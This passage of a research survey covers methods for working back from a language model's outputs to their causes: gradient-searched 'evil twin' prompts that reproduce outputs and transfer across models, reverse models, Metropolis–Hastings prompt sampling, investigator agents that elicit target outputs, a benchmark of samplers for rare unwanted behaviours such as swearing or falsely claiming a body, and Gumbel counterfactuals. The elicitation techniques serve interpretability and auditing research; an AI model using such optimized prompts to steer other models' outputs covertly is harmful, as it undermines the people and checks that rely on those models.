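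Three raters, one of them an author, then judged prompts for 60 features. For each feature, they saw an explanation, some dataset examples and three prompts in random order, one each from greedy coordinate gradient, the same method with a fluency penalty, and ADAPT. They rated each prompt from 1 (no discernible pattern) to 5 (an obvious pattern that matched the examples). Agreement between raters, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.650, where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect agreement.

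For the search without a fluency penalty, the correlation between activation and rating was 0.645, so activation accounts for about 42% of the variation in the ratings. Prompts that activated a feature more strongly than any dataset example were nearly all interpretable, even when they didn't make sense as sentences. Adding the penalty made no significant difference to the ratings, but ADAPT's prompts received significantly higher ratings than those of the other two methods.

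This is good evidence that the searches usually find the pattern a feature responds to in ordinary text, rather than an unrelated string that happens to activate it. But the raters already had an explanation written by the researchers when they judged the prompts. Recognising a known pattern in a garbled prompt is easier than discovering an unknown one, and the study didn't test whether the raters could discover one.

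### Evil twins

Melamed, McCabe and colleagues (2023), in *Prompts have evil twins*, searched for prompts that reproduce a model's outputs. They took an ordinary prompt p*, sampled 100 responses d₁, …, d₁₀₀ to it, and looked for the prompt p that made those responses most probable:

maximise Σᵢ log P(dᵢ | p).

This is a maximum-likelihood objective. It is equivalent to minimising an estimate of the distance between the two prompts, which they define as the Kullback–Leibler divergence between their distributions over whole responses:

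distance(p*, p) = average of [log P(d | p*) − log P(d | p)],

where the average is over responses d to the original prompt. The first term doesn't depend on p, so the prompt with the highest likelihood also has the smallest estimated distance. The search can therefore work from the responses without knowing the original prompt. Like any search for the best fit, it ignores how likely anyone is to write the prompt.

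Melamed and colleagues ran greedy coordinate gradient on Vicuna-7B with 100 prompts from a collection of instructions. As a comparison, they gave GPT-4 the responses to these prompts and asked it to guess the prompts. The best searches started from GPT-4's guesses. The resulting prompts were usually unreadable but had nearly the same effect on the model as the originals, so Melamed and colleagues call them "evil twins".

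| Original prompt | Distance of GPT-4's guess | Distance of the evil twin |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "Name two ways to aerate soil." | 19.4 | 3.7 |
| "Describe the star formation process." | 16.3 | 4.4 |
| "Create a data model for a driver on a car-sharing platform" | 15.9 | 1.6 |
| "Identify the associations to the following word: eternity." | 12.9 | 3.9 |

Evil twins had a smaller distance than GPT-4's guesses for 92 of the 100 prompts, but for only 54 when the search started from arbitrary tokens.

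For the prompt about stars, GPT-4 guessed "What leads to the creation of new stars?", which is a reasonable paraphrase. Its distance of 16.3 means that a typical response to the original prompt is about e^16.3, or 12 million, times less probable after the paraphrase. Small differences multiply over a long text, so in a response of 100 tokens, this would amount to making each token about 15% less probable. After the evil twin, the response is about 80 times less probable. The distance is sensitive to small differences in wording and format, so a paraphrase with a higher distance can still lead to the same answer.

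The twins are partly intelligible. The one for the soil prompt, "Argaacter aerate soil kar két waysierno", includes "aerate soil", "ways" and "két", which is Hungarian for "two". GPT-4's guess, "How can I aerate soil in my garden?", is readable but omits the original prompt's request for two ways.

Many of the twins also work on other models. Melamed and colleagues gave the 100 twins from Vicuna-7B to a range of models and had GPT-4 judge, on a scale of 1 to 3, how well each response answered the original prompt. The top score went to 71 responses from Vicuna-7B itself, 75 from Gemini Pro, 62 from GPT-4 and 36 from Claude 3 Haiku, so the twins worked about as well on some other models as on the one they came from. This test is looser than the distance, because a response can answer the original prompt well even if that prompt was unlikely to produce it. Among Pythia models of different sizes,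 twins from larger models worked well on smaller ones, but less well in the other direction.

Penalising improbable wording made the twins more readable but less accurate. The penalised twin came closer to the original than the unpenalised one in only 30% of cases. A similar penalty made little difference to interpretability in the ADAPT study. Fluency seems to matter more for finding out what a user could have typed than for finding out what a feature represents.

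### The same output by another route

Two prompts can lead to the same output through different parts of the model. This is the main objection to studying an evil twin to learn how the model handles the original prompt, even if the two prompts have almost the same effect.

*Unnatural language processing* (Kervadec, Franzon and Baroni, 2023) compared human-written and machine-made prompts in two small models, OPT-350m and OPT-1.3b. The models had to complete facts, such as which continent a place belongs to. People wrote some of the templates, like "[X] belongs to the continent of [Y]". A gradient-based search over tokens produced others, like "[X] Antarctica = sequelsStationrough [Y]". A third kind of prompt consisted of five vectors that don't correspond to any tokens. The machine-made templates worked better. In OPT-1.3b, average accuracy was 28.8% for human templates, 46.1% for machine-made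 tokens and 58.0% for vectors.

Kervadec and colleagues then checked which MLP units each template activated. They counted a unit as active if its value was above zero for more than 20% of the subjects inserted into the template. The overlap between two templates is the number of units both activate, divided by the number at least one activates. If one template activates units 1 to 4 and the other units 3 to 6, they share two units out of six, for an overlap of 33%.

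Templates of the same kind overlapped by 33% to 66%, compared with 13% to 26% for templates of different kinds. Simple classifiers could also distinguish the kinds using the activations in any layer, even when Kervadec and colleagues trained the classifiers on some types of facts and tested them on others.

In OPT-350m, the correlation between how much two templates' active units overlapped and how often they gave the same answer was 0.66 for two human templates and 0.01 for a human template and a machine-made one. In OPT-1.3b, the figures were 0.60 and 0.13. So when a human template and a machine-made one give the same answers, that is almost no evidence that they activate the same units.

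The units also seemed to differ in which words they responded to. In OPT-350m, units typical of human templates responded most to ordinary words such as "why" and "really", while units typical of machine-made tokens often responded to programming terms such as "iterator" and "filename". This evidence is weaker because it comes from only 14 and 4 units, respectively. In OPT-1.3b, the units for machine-made tokens responded to ordinary words more often, and the overlap between kinds also tended to be higher. The difference might therefore shrink in larger models, but two models aren't enough to establish a trend.

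Some of the low overlap may be due to differences in wording. The human templates for a fact were near-paraphrases that shared many words with each other but few with the machine-made prompts. Any two prompts with very different wording might activate different units, even if both were normal English, and Kervadec and colleagues didn't include a comparison that would rule this out. They also measured which units were active without intervening on them, so some of the differences may not affect the answer. Their machine-made prompts were optimised to give correct answers, not to imitate a particular human prompt, so they aren't evil twins in Melamed and colleagues' sense.

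Cardoso and colleagues argue that searching for prompts that excite a feature avoids much of this problem. Many mechanisms can produce a given output, but a search that targets a feature fixes part of the mechanism, namely the feature itself and whatever later layers do with it. It does not fix what happens in earlier layers, because different computations there could activate the same feature. Thompson and colleagues also raise this possibility, and would like future searches to aim for "mechanistic diversity", meaning a range of prompts that activate one feature through different earlier parts of the model.

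Research on images suggests that an input optimised to activate a unit may not show what the unit responds to in natural inputs. In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) compared how vision models process natural and optimised images. If an optimised image of a cat shows what the model looks for in real cats, the two should activate similar units in the intermediate layers. They found that the model mostly processed the optimised images along different paths. They also showed that someone could exploit this difference by adding a small circuit that detects optimised images. With the circuit in place, optimising an image for a unit that responded to feathers in real photographs produced a picture of a doughnut. Doing this to every unit in the last layer lowered the model's accuracy by only 0.4 percentage points.

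### How unreadable the twins are

Rakotonirina, Kervadec and colleagues (2024) argue in *Evil twins are not that evil* that machine-made prompts are less mysterious than they look. They had Pythia-6.9B continue Wikipedia passages, which averaged 39 tokens, by always choosing its top-scoring token. They then searched for ten-token prompts that produced exactly the same continuation as one of the passages, and found 208.

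They first deleted as many tokens as they could without changing the continuation. This shortened 73% of the machine-made prompts and removed about a fifth of all tokens. The search has to fill ten positions even when fewer would be enough, so some of the gibberish is padding.

The last token could almost never be removed. It usually led naturally into the continuation, even when nothing else in the prompt resembled normal text. In one case, the original passage ended with a named magazine critic, the word "wrote" and an opening quotation mark, and the model continued with a quotation from a film review. Removing the unnecessary tokens from the machine-made prompt left "pulls Ryan critics embry" and an opening quotation mark. The word "critics" and the quotation mark make it fairly easy to see why the model would quote a review.

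They then replaced each remaining token with each of 10,000 common tokens. Some tokens were fillers, which had to be present but could be almost any token. Others were keywords that only a few related words could replace, such as "Irish" for "Ireland". Changing a keyword sometimes changed the continuation in a predictable way. Replacing "Phoenix" with "Toronto" in one prompt changed "the largest city in Arizona" to "the largest city in Canada".

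This seems to conflict with the results of Melamed and colleagues, who also replaced single tokens, using a marker for an unknown token, and found that this disturbed evil twins more than it disturbed ordinary prompts. But they measured the change in the whole distribution of responses, which can shift noticeably while the top-scoring continuation stays the same. A single fixed marker may also be a particularly disruptive replacement. Both studies show that most of a twin's tokens affect the output, though many don't have to be the exact tokens the search found.

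The prompts are still a long way from normal language. Shuffling the tokens stopped the prompts from producing the continuation, even when the last token stayed in place, so the order of the keywords matters too. The four authors, who had already seen the continuation, could often identify the important tokens. The tokens they marked as important had a median of 2 possible replacements, versus 15 for the others. This suggests that people can make sense of such prompts in hindsight, but it doesn't show that they could predict what a prompt will do.

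In *Unnatural Languages Are Not Bugs but Features for LLMs*, Duan, Zhao and colleagues (2025) provide further evidence that unreadable text can carry usable meaning. They turned short passages about made-up entities into garbled strings, using two models to guide the search, and then asked five other models questions about them in normal English. The models answered 80% correctly, compared with 98% for the original passages. Accuracy was 54% when the strings contained only the passage's shuffled words and some extra symbols, so the search had added something beyond a list of keywords. Duan and colleagues selected strings that models could translate back into the original passage, whereas Melamed and colleagues selected evil twins only for matching outputs. It is therefore less surprising that Duan and colleagues' strings keep their meaning than that evil twins do.

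Rakotonirina and colleagues found that the same changes had similar effects on normal prompts. On average, they could delete 61% of the tokens in the original Wikipedia passages without changing the continuation, and the last token was again the most important. They conclude that machine-made prompts exploit the way models process language in general. This makes a completely separate mechanism for gibberish less plausible, but it doesn't answer the objection. They changed the text and observed the output, and the output can depend on keywords in the same way for two prompts even if the model processes those keywords with different units.

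### Using a found prompt to study the mechanism

Finding a prompt that produces an output or activates a feature shows that the text is sufficient to do so, which is causal evidence about the text. *Prompting as Scientific Inquiry* (2025) distinguishes between changing a prompt, which can show how inputs affect behaviour, and changing a model's components, which can show how the components affect it. Finding an evil twin, a different prompt with the same effect, involves changing only the prompt, and the twin may not be close to the prompt that was really used.

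Finding out whether two prompts share a mechanism requires intervening on the model. Suppose patching has shown that the original prompt needs a particular attention head to produce its output. The investigator can disable that head and run the other prompt. If the model still produces the output, the other prompt doesn't need the head, and conclusions about it may not apply to the original. If the output disappears, both prompts depend on at least that head, and the investigator can then test other components. In the story about the healthcare plan, disabling features related to illness should remove the effect of the sentence about shingles but not the effect of a sentence about careless planning.

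Prompts found by searching also help researchers decide what to test. The "example" neuron's response to "ie for example" suggests that it adds up signals from separate parts of the model. If so, disabling the part that detects "i.e." should stop the neuron from responding to "i.e." but not to "for example".

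## Sampling the causes of an outcome in proportion to their probability

A prompt search returns the text that best fits an output, even if nobody would type it. To learn what usually leads to an output, researchers need samples from the posterior, so that a cause behind half of the cases makes up about half of the samples. Bayes' rule gives the posterior directly when there are only two candidate prompts, but when any text is a candidate, researchers have to build a sampler, a program that draws causes with roughly the right probabilities. They have done this with language models that write from right to left and with investigator models that learn to propose prompts for a given output.

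### Language models that write backwards

A reverse language model predicts each token from the tokens that come after it. In *LEDOM*, Yin, Cheng and colleagues (2025) trained reverse models with 2 billion and 7 billion parameters by reversing the token order in a dataset of 435 billion tokens of general text, mathematics and code. They also trained ordinary forward models of the same sizes on the same data.

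In principle, both directions describe the same distribution over whole texts. For a text of two tokens a and b,

P(a, b) = P(a) × P(b | a) = P(b) × P(a | b).

LEDOM learned more slowly than its forward counterpart and ended with a higher loss. Yin and colleagues suggest that a token is on average more uncertain given the text after it than given the text before it. This can't be the whole explanation, because a text's total uncertainty, and therefore its average per token, is the same in both directions. More likely, backward patterns are harder for a model of limited size to learn. The 7-billion-parameter LEDOM also scored below its counterpart on every benchmark, for example 39% against 57% on TriviaQA.

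LEDOM is better at writing text that could have come before a given passage. Given the sentence "That is why Mike gave up his job and started his own business", it wrote that Mike was the first college graduate in his family and had a good job, but not the one he wanted for life. Given a calculation that 3 eggs a day for 7 days is 21 eggs, it wrote a word problem about a cat that loves eggs.

These continuations reflect what usually comes first in LEDOM's training text. If D is the distribution of that text, a perfect reverse model gives

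D(x | y) = D(y | x) × D(x) / D(y)

for a prompt x and a response y. The posterior for a particular target model has that model's own P(y | x) in place of D(y | x), and the two can be very different. Suppose that people write "Great question!" after one thoughtful question in ten and almost never after a trivial one, while a certain chatbot writes it after every question. A reverse model trained on human text would attribute the chatbot's "Great question!" to a thoughtful question. For the chatbot, the phrase is no evidence at all about what the user asked. Suhail and colleagues avoid this problem in PTP by training their reverse model on text that the target itself generated.

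A reverse model can still be useful for judging whether a response fits a prompt. Yin and colleagues fine-tuned LEDOM on mathematical reasoning, had other models write 64 solutions to each problem, and chose the solution with the highest value of

P_forward(solution | problem)^(1−λ) × P_reverse(problem | solution)^λ,

where λ sets the weight of the backward probability. In one case the forward model's favourite solution ignored the fact that a download had to restart. The problem was hard to reconstruct from that solution, so its score dropped. On AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition problems, this raised the score of QwenMath from 16.7% to 23.3%, or from five problems to seven. The forward probability here comes from a different model than the backward one, so better answers don't show that LEDOM's probabilities match any target's posterior. Yin and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has established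 how good the match is for text unlike LEDOM's training data.

### Correcting a reverse model with the target's probabilities

Nando Tezoh and colleagues use a reverse model only for a first guess. For *BayesPrompt*, they fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B on search questions with short answers, then fine-tuned another copy on the same pairs with the tokens reversed. Given the answer "Roger Federer", the reverse copy writes a question that might have led to it. The Metropolis–Hastings algorithm then edits this question repeatedly, using the forward model's probabilities to decide which edits to keep:

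1. It picks a random position and replaces a token there (60% of the time), inserts one (20%) or deletes one (20%). New tokens come from the forward model, which uses the text to the left, or from the reverse model, which uses the text to the right and the answer.
2. It runs the forward model on the old and the new question to find π(q) = P(answer | q) × P(q) for each.
3. It accepts the new question with probability

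   min(1, [π(new) × Q(old | new)] / [π(old) × Q(new | old)]),

   where Q(new | old) is the probability of proposing that edit. Otherwise it keeps the old question.

The Q terms correct for edits that are easier to propose than to undo. Since only the ratio of the two π values matters, the algorithm never has to compute P(answer), which would require summing over all possible questions. In the earlier example with prompts A and B, the products were 0.09 and 0.08. A chain that always proposes switching to the other prompt would accept every move from B to A and eight out of nine moves from A to B. Over a long run, it would spend 53% of its steps at A, which is A's posterior probability.

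The guarantee holds only if the chain runs long enough. Nando Tezoh and colleagues report that their chains accepted about 2% of proposals, which they attribute to good starting points. But a chain that rejects 98% of edits may also just be slow to reach other kinds of question. Chains with forward proposals and chains with reverse proposals reached about the same average probability. However, both kinds started from questions written by the reverse model, and they could agree on the average without having found all the likely questions.

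The sampled questions are much more readable than those from gradient-based searches. When a language model judged which question led most naturally to the answer, it chose the sampled one for 329 of 371 answers. But the competing searches had started from random tokens. When greedy coordinate gradient with a fluency penalty started from the same questions as the sampler, it came fairly close to the sampler on both fluency and the probability of the answer.

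One original question was "who has the maximum number of wimbledon singles title", and its answer was Roger Federer. From that answer, the sampler produced a question about who won a best men's player award in 2018. Another was "who is the youngest formula 1 world champion", with the answer Sebastian Vettel. For this one, the sampler produced "what is the most racing drivers worldwide today", to which the model answered Lewis Hamilton. A judge can tell whether such questions are plausible and grammatical, but not whether the sampler produces each kind of question in proportion to its probability.

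### Training an investigator to approximate the posterior

Metropolis–Hastings has to start again for every output. An investigator model does most of its computation during training and can then propose prompts for any output directly. Li, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) trained one for Llama 3.1 8B in *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents*, using another copy of the same model as the investigator.

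For a given output y, let q(x) be the probability that the investigator proposes prompt x. In its basic form, the training objective is to maximise

L = average of [log P(y | x) + log P(x) − log q(x)],

where the average is over prompts drawn from q, and both P's come from the target model. The reward, log P(y | x), is high for prompts that make the output likely. The fluency term, log P(x), is high for prompts that the target considers probable text. The average of −log q(x) is the investigator's entropy, which is high when it spreads its proposals over many prompts.

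These three terms together lead to the posterior. By the definition of conditional probability, P(y | x) × P(x) = P(x | y) × P(y), so

L = log P(y) − average of [log q(x) − log P(x | y)].

The average on the right is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from q to the posterior. It is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical. The investigator can't change log P(y), so it maximises L by proposing each prompt with exactly its posterior probability.

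In the example with prompts A and B, an investigator without the entropy term would settle on one of them, as a prompt search does. With all three terms, the best mixture is 53% A and 47% B. This gives L = log 0.17, or −1.77, compared with −2.41 for always proposing A and −2.53 for always proposing B.

The derivation requires equal weights for the three terms, but Li and colleagues set the weight of entropy to 0.6 and that of fluency to 0.1 in their main test. The best investigator then proposes prompts in proportion to

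P(y | x)^1.67 × P(x)^0.17.

A prompt's fit now counts ten times as much as its probability. In the example, this would raise B's share from 47% to 96%. Such an investigator is useful for finding prompts that work, but its proposals don't reliably show which prompts are common.

Training began with a million 64-token passages of web text. The target continued each passage with its top-scoring tokens, and the investigator learned to predict the passage from the continuation, so its training was specific to that target. The investigator then proposed five prompts for each output, and direct preference optimisation (DPO) trained it to favour the prompts that made the target more likely to produce that output.

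DPO improved the reward but made the proposals less varied. To get the output "most inexhaustible source of magic", some versions of the investigator mostly proposed prompts like "repeat after me, most inexhaustible source of magic". These prompts work because language models tend to repeat text, but they don't explain why a model would write the phrase without being told to.

The low weight on fluency helps to explain the collapse. A prompt that contains the whole output is about as improbable as the output alone would be as a prompt. With full weight on log P(x), repeating the output would gain little, because the loss in fluency would cancel most of the added reward. The loss is small here because the weight is only a tenth of that.

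Li and colleagues dealt with the collapse by training several investigators in turn, using a version of the Frank–Wolfe optimisation algorithm. The reward for each new investigator was

log P(y | x) − 0.5 × log q_prev(x),

where q_prev is the average of the earlier investigators. Prompts that they already propose often have a high q_prev and lose reward, so the new investigator has to find something else.

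| Investigator | Average log-probability of the output | Best of several proposals | Entropy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trained on the target's continuations only | −1.23 | −0.84 | 0.90 |
| After DPO | −0.92 | −0.62 | 0.40 |
| Second investigator | −1.41 | −1.07 | 2.58 |
| Third investigator | −1.26 | −0.89 | 1.66 |
| Fourth investigator | −1.02 | −0.60 | 1.09 |
| All four combined | −1.15 | −0.53 | 1.43 |

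One test output was a passage on red pandas that begins mid-sentence with "Long and 3-6 kg in weight". The DPO investigator proposed a prompt that already contained most of the passage. The second investigator proposed a fact sheet on the animal, and the third proposed a news report about a genetic study. The fact sheet and the news report both break off after a length in feet, so "long" is the natural next word.

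Higher entropy shows that the investigators found more varied prompts, but they may still not propose them in the right proportions. Li and colleagues knew which passage had produced each test output, but one true prompt per output isn't enough to estimate a whole distribution. Measuring how faithful a sampler is requires many samples from the true posterior.

### A billion responses as ground truth

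Xun and colleagues collected true samples by brute force. For *PosteriorBench*, they chose 20 short English prompts from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, and generated 50 million responses to each with Qwen3.5-0.8B. This model is small enough to run a billion times, and they limited each response to 50 tokens.

They labelled every response for seven behaviours that a simple text pattern can detect: em dashes, Chinese characters, mentions of ChatGPT, a swear word, mentions of goblins, a word repeated three times in a row, and phrases of the form "it's not X, it's Y". These stand in for unwanted behaviours that developers look for, such as switching language or swearing.

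If S is the set of responses that show a behaviour, the posterior is

P(y | S) = P(y) / P(S) for responses in S, and 0 for all others.

If a behaviour occurs once in 100,000 runs, a response that shows it and occurs once in a billion runs has a posterior probability of 1 in 10,000. Sampling responses and keeping only those that show the behaviour gives exact samples from the posterior distribution, and the fraction kept estimates P(S), the probability of the behaviour.

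Of the 140 combinations of prompt and behaviour, 108 had at least 500 examples. From these, Xun and colleagues took the rarest, the median and the most common combination for each behaviour, giving 21 tasks with probabilities from about 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻¹. The most likely behaviour was a Chinese character in an answer about the mascot of the Tokyo Skytree (about one in ten), and the least likely was a mention of ChatGPT in a made-up wrestling match (about one in 100,000). For each task they set aside 250 true samples that the competing methods could not use.

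A sampler must show the behaviour in at least 10% of its responses and use at most twice as much compute per response as the original model. Without these limits, the best method would be to run the original model forwards until the behaviour appeared, since this is perfectly faithful.

### Coverage and realism

A sampler can be unfaithful by missing responses that the model does produce, or by producing responses that the model hardly ever would. Xun and colleagues measure these two faults with the two directions of the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Writing p for the true posterior and q for the sampler's distribution over responses that show the behaviour,

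forward KL = average over true samples of log [p(y) / q(y)],
reverse KL = average over the sampler's responses of log [q(y) / p(y)].

Forward KL measures coverage. It is high when the sampler gives low probability to responses that are common in the true posterior. Reverse KL measures realism, and it is high when the sampler often produces responses that are very rare in the true posterior. Both are zero for a perfect sampler.

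Suppose that a model's mentions of ChatGPT came in only three forms, and compare two imperfect samplers:

| | Lists it as an AI tool | Recommends it for writing posts | Introduces itself as ChatGPT | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| True posterior | 50% | 49.9% | 0.1% | 0 | 0 |
| Narrow sampler | 99% | 0.9% | 0.1% | 1.66 | 0.64 |
| Unrealistic sampler | 25% | 25% | 50% | 0.69 | 2.76 |

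The narrow sampler almost never produces one of the two common forms, so its forward KL is higher. The unrealistic sampler produces both, but half of its responses take a form that the model uses once in a thousand cases, so its reverse KL is high.

The investigator's objective includes only the reverse KL divergence. An investigator that never proposed one of two equally likely causes would have a reverse KL of log 2, or 0.69, but an infinite forward KL. If the investigator can't learn the whole posterior, the objective therefore penalizes it less for leaving causes out than for proposing unlikely ones. PosteriorBench caps each response's contribution to the forward KL at 50 so that one missed response doesn't determine the result.

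The actual divergences are much larger than in the example because they measure differences in exact wording and, as with the evil twins, add up over a text. A reverse KL of 25 over 50 tokens is a factor of about 1.6 in probability per token.

### What faithful samples cost

The samplers that need the least compute add a system prompt, a standing instruction that the model receives before the user's message. Xun and colleagues tried one fixed instruction per behaviour, such as telling the model to mention ChatGPT in the first sentence. They also had another language model write over a thousand candidate prompts for each task and selected the best. Steering instead adds a fixed vector to the model's hidden states. This vector is the average hidden state of responses that show the behaviour minus the average of responses that avoid it.

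The most direct training method is to run the original model until it has produced enough examples of the behaviour, then fine-tune it on them. To save computation, several earlier methods train the sampler on its own responses, which should show the behaviour more often as training goes on. Xun and colleagues measured the computation needed to build each sampler in inferences, where generating a response, computing its probability or taking a training step on it each counts as one.

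Prompting and steering stopped improving after about 100,000 inferences, with divergence still high in both directions. Fine-tuning on true samples kept improving, but caught up only after about a million inferences. None of the earlier training methods clearly beat it with the same number of inferences. On the rarest tasks, they often failed completely because they found too few examples to learn from.

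Fine-tuning on true samples therefore gives the most faithful results, but collecting those samples takes many runs of the model, which a sampler is supposed to avoid. A million inferences yielded a median of 304 true samples for training, and would yield only about ten for a behaviour with a probability of 10⁻⁵. The fine-tuned model does learn something general from its training set, since it matched the held-out samples better than a sampler that simply replayed that set. But an investigator who can run the model millions of times could often just read the examples those runs produce.

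Making a behaviour frequent also tends to make it less faithful. At about 500,000 inferences, the fine-tuned models had an average forward KL of 10.0 and a reverse KL of 17.2. When Xun and colleagues lowered the required frequency from 10% to 1%, they could submit versions from earlier in training, and the averages fell to 4.6 and 7.4.

The same conflict affects the choice of system prompt. For reviews of *The Old Man and the Sea* that contain an em dash, the prompt that produced em dashes most often told the model to put them around its section headings. The dashes appeared in 99% of responses, but as part of a template that the model would rarely use on its own, and the reverse KL was 32.9. A prompt that asked for em dashes within normal sentences produced them in only 17% of responses, but its reverse KL was lower, at 16.0. Fine-tuning on true samples gave a reverse KL of 0.3.

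The method that chose the more natural prompt comes from *WeirdChat* (Chowdhury, Laidlaw and colleagues, 2026), a catalogue of more than 1,300 behavioural patterns that automated searches had found in language models. In its simplest form, it scores a sampler by

log(fraction of responses with the behaviour) + average of [log P(y) − log Q(y)],

where the average is over the responses that show the behaviour, and P(y) and Q(y) are their probabilities under the original model and the sampler. This equals log P(S) minus the reverse KL, the same form as the investigator's objective. Since log P(S) is the same for all candidates, it ranks them by realism without requiring any true samples. It can't detect missing responses, because it looks only at what the sampler produces. Xun and colleagues improved coverage by choosing at random among 16 good prompts for each response, which lowered the forward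 KL and left the reverse KL about the same. They also lowered both by blending the sampler's next-token probabilities with the original model's. Neither change brought the prompts close to the true posterior.

Whether steering worked depended more on which behaviour was targeted than on how rare it was. Across all 108 combinations, steering always reached the required frequency for em dashes, Chinese characters, swearing and repeated words, and never for ChatGPT, goblins or "it's not X, it's Y".

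### How an unfaithful sampler distorts an explanation

An unfaithful sampler presents unusual routes to a behaviour as typical ones. In one task, the user asks for major social networking tools, and the model mentions ChatGPT in about one response in 20,000. Xun and colleagues show one randomly chosen response from the true posterior and one from each sampler:

| Source of the response | How often it mentions ChatGPT | Forward KL | Reverse KL | How ChatGPT comes up |
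| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original model | 0.005% | 0 | 0 | In a list, under AI tools |
| Fine-tuned on true samples | 40% | 2.6 | 2.6 | In a list, under AI tools |
| System prompt with the best score | 83% | 18.2 | 8.6 | The model introduces itself as ChatGPT |
| Mixture of 16 system prompts | 61% | 13.0 | 9.5 | The model introduces itself as ChatGPT |
| Fixed instruction | 70% | 22.0 | 25.6 | As a source of the model's knowledge |

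An investigator who saw only the responses from system prompts would probably conclude that Qwen mentions ChatGPT because it is confused about its identity. They might then search the training data for conversations in which an assistant calls itself ChatGPT. The true sample suggests a more ordinary explanation, that the model interprets "tools" broadly and adds a category for AI. A single sample can't show how common each cause is, but the high divergences confirm that the prompted responses are far from typical.

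Swearing shows a similar pattern. When asked whether it is healthy to feel empathy for video game characters, the original model swore in about one response in 56,000. In the true sample, the swear word appears in a quotation from angry players. In most of the responses from prompted samplers, the assistant itself swears, sometimes at the user. The true sample would lead an investigator to look at how the model quotes people, while the prompted samplers' responses would lead them to look at why it becomes hostile.

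The distortion can carry over into research on the model's internals. Suppose the investigator uses activation patching to find which parts of the model produce the word "ChatGPT", but leaves the system prompt in place. Patching may then correctly identify the parts that follow the instruction, even if they play no role when the model mentions ChatGPT unprompted. Removing the system prompt and giving the original model only the sampled response avoids this error, but the response may still be one the model would hardly ever write.

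In theory, an investigator can correct the proportions by weighting each sampled response by P(y)/Q(y), its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the sampler. This is importance sampling. It works only if the sampler produces the common responses often enough to give them their proper weight, which takes roughly

e^(forward KL) / (fraction of responses with the behaviour)

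draws. For the best-scoring system prompt in the ChatGPT task, that is about 97 million. The same number of ordinary runs would produce nearly 5,000 true samples, so it would be better not to use the sampler at all. The fine-tuned model would need only about 34 draws, but it took millions of inferences to build.

Xun and colleagues tested this by using the samplers to estimate how often each behaviour occurs. With 960 draws, estimates from the best prompts were typically off by a factor of 20 to 90, and those from the most compute-intensive fine-tuned models by a factor of about 4. Most samplers with too few draws underestimated how often the behaviour occurs. A developer who relied on them would therefore underestimate the risk as well as misunderstand the cause.

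### From responses to prompts

PosteriorBench keeps the prompt fixed and samples only the response, so its samples can show how a response leads up to a behaviour but not which prompts trigger it. Xun and colleagues suggest sampling prompts too, by using a second language model to simulate users. It would write each kind of prompt about as often as real users do, and the target model would answer. The prompts whose responses show the behaviour would then be samples of its causes.

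This is harder, partly because the result depends on how well the simulated users match the real ones, just as the posterior for prompts A and B depends on how often users send each of them. The sampler also has to get the wording of both texts right, and divergence adds up over their tokens. A behaviour may also depend on two rare events at once. If one prompt in 1,000 can trigger it, and does so in one response out of 1,000, finding one example takes a million forward runs on average.

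The existing samplers already do worse on slightly more realistic problems with a fixed prompt. Xun and colleagues repeated some prompting and steering tests on models with 27 billion and 31 billion parameters, and the divergences were still high. They also tried two behaviours from Chowdhury and colleagues' catalogue that only another language model could recognise, in responses of up to 2,048 tokens. Every method did worse on these behaviours than on the main tasks. One of the behaviours, falsely claiming to have a physical body, occurred in about one response in 1,200. Xun and colleagues had 2,860 true samples of it for fine-tuning, but the model reached the required 10% only after it had begun to overfit them.

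## Replaying an observed output with the same random draws

Ravfogel and colleagues work back from an output to the random draws used to pick each token, whereas the methods so far have mostly worked back to the text that led to the output. They take a sentence a model has written, infer random draws that would have produced it, change the model, and run the changed model with the same draws. This estimates what the sentence would have been if the changed model had written it.

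### Pearl's three levels

Judea Pearl sorts causal questions into three levels: association, intervention and counterfactual. *Learning Generalized Gumbel-max Causal Mechanisms* (Lorberbom, Maddison and colleagues, 2021) explains them using a hospital with two treatments. Association covers what one can learn by watching, such as how often patients on each treatment have recovered. Intervention covers what happens when doctors choose the treatment, which they can measure by giving it to new patients. Counterfactual questions are about cases that have already happened, such as whether a patient who recovered on one treatment would also have recovered on the other. Nobody can treat her again under the same conditions, so no experiment can answer this directly.

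To measure association in a language model, researchers might count how often its past outputs mention the Louvre and Paris together. To study an intervention, they might edit the model so that it places the Louvre in Rome, run it many times and count again. To answer a counterfactual question, they would take one sentence that the original model wrote and work out how the edited model would have written it.

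Running the edited model again doesn't answer that question, because new random draws could change the sentence even without the edit. This problem disappears only if the model always picks its top-scoring token, because then there is no randomness to hold fixed.

### The Gumbel-max trick

To hold chance fixed, one first has to separate it from the rest of the calculation. The Gumbel-max trick does this by adding a random number U to the logit ℓ of every token v and taking the token with the highest total:

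next token = argmaxᵥ (ℓᵥ + Uᵥ).

The random numbers are independent and come from the standard Gumbel distribution, for which P(U ≤ x) = exp(−e^(−x)). A program can generate one as −log(−log r), where r is a random number between 0 and 1. About 90% of the values lie between −1.1 and 3.

This procedure picks each token with exactly its softmax probability. For token m to win with a total of x, every other total must be below x. Multiplying the density of m's total at x by the probability that all the others are lower gives

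e^(ℓₘ − x) × exp(−Z e^(−x)),

where Z is the sum of e^ℓ over all tokens. The integral of this over all x is e^ℓₘ/Z, which is the softmax. All the randomness is now in the U's, and once they are known, the model's whole output follows by a fixed calculation.

Oberst and Sontag (2019) had already used the trick for counterfactuals in *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models*. They wanted to know which hospital patients would have fared differently if an algorithm had chosen their treatment.

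### Inferring the draws

Usually nobody has recorded the draws behind a piece of text, but the text constrains them, because each token that appeared must have had the highest total at its position. Many sets of draws meet this condition, so Ravfogel and colleagues sample from the posterior over draws, which they call hindsight Gumbel sampling. The method works as follows at each position of the observed text.

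1. Run the original model on the text up to that point to get the logits.
2. Draw the winning total from a Gumbel distribution shifted by log Z. The highest total has this distribution whichever token wins.
3. Draw a total for every other token from a Gumbel distribution shifted by that token's logit, allowing only values below the winning total.
4. Subtract each token's logit from its total. What remains is that token's noise.

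The edited model then starts from the same prompt. At each position, it computes logits using its own earlier tokens as context, adds the stored noise, and picks the token with the highest total. If the new text runs longer than the old one, the model uses fresh noise for the extra positions.

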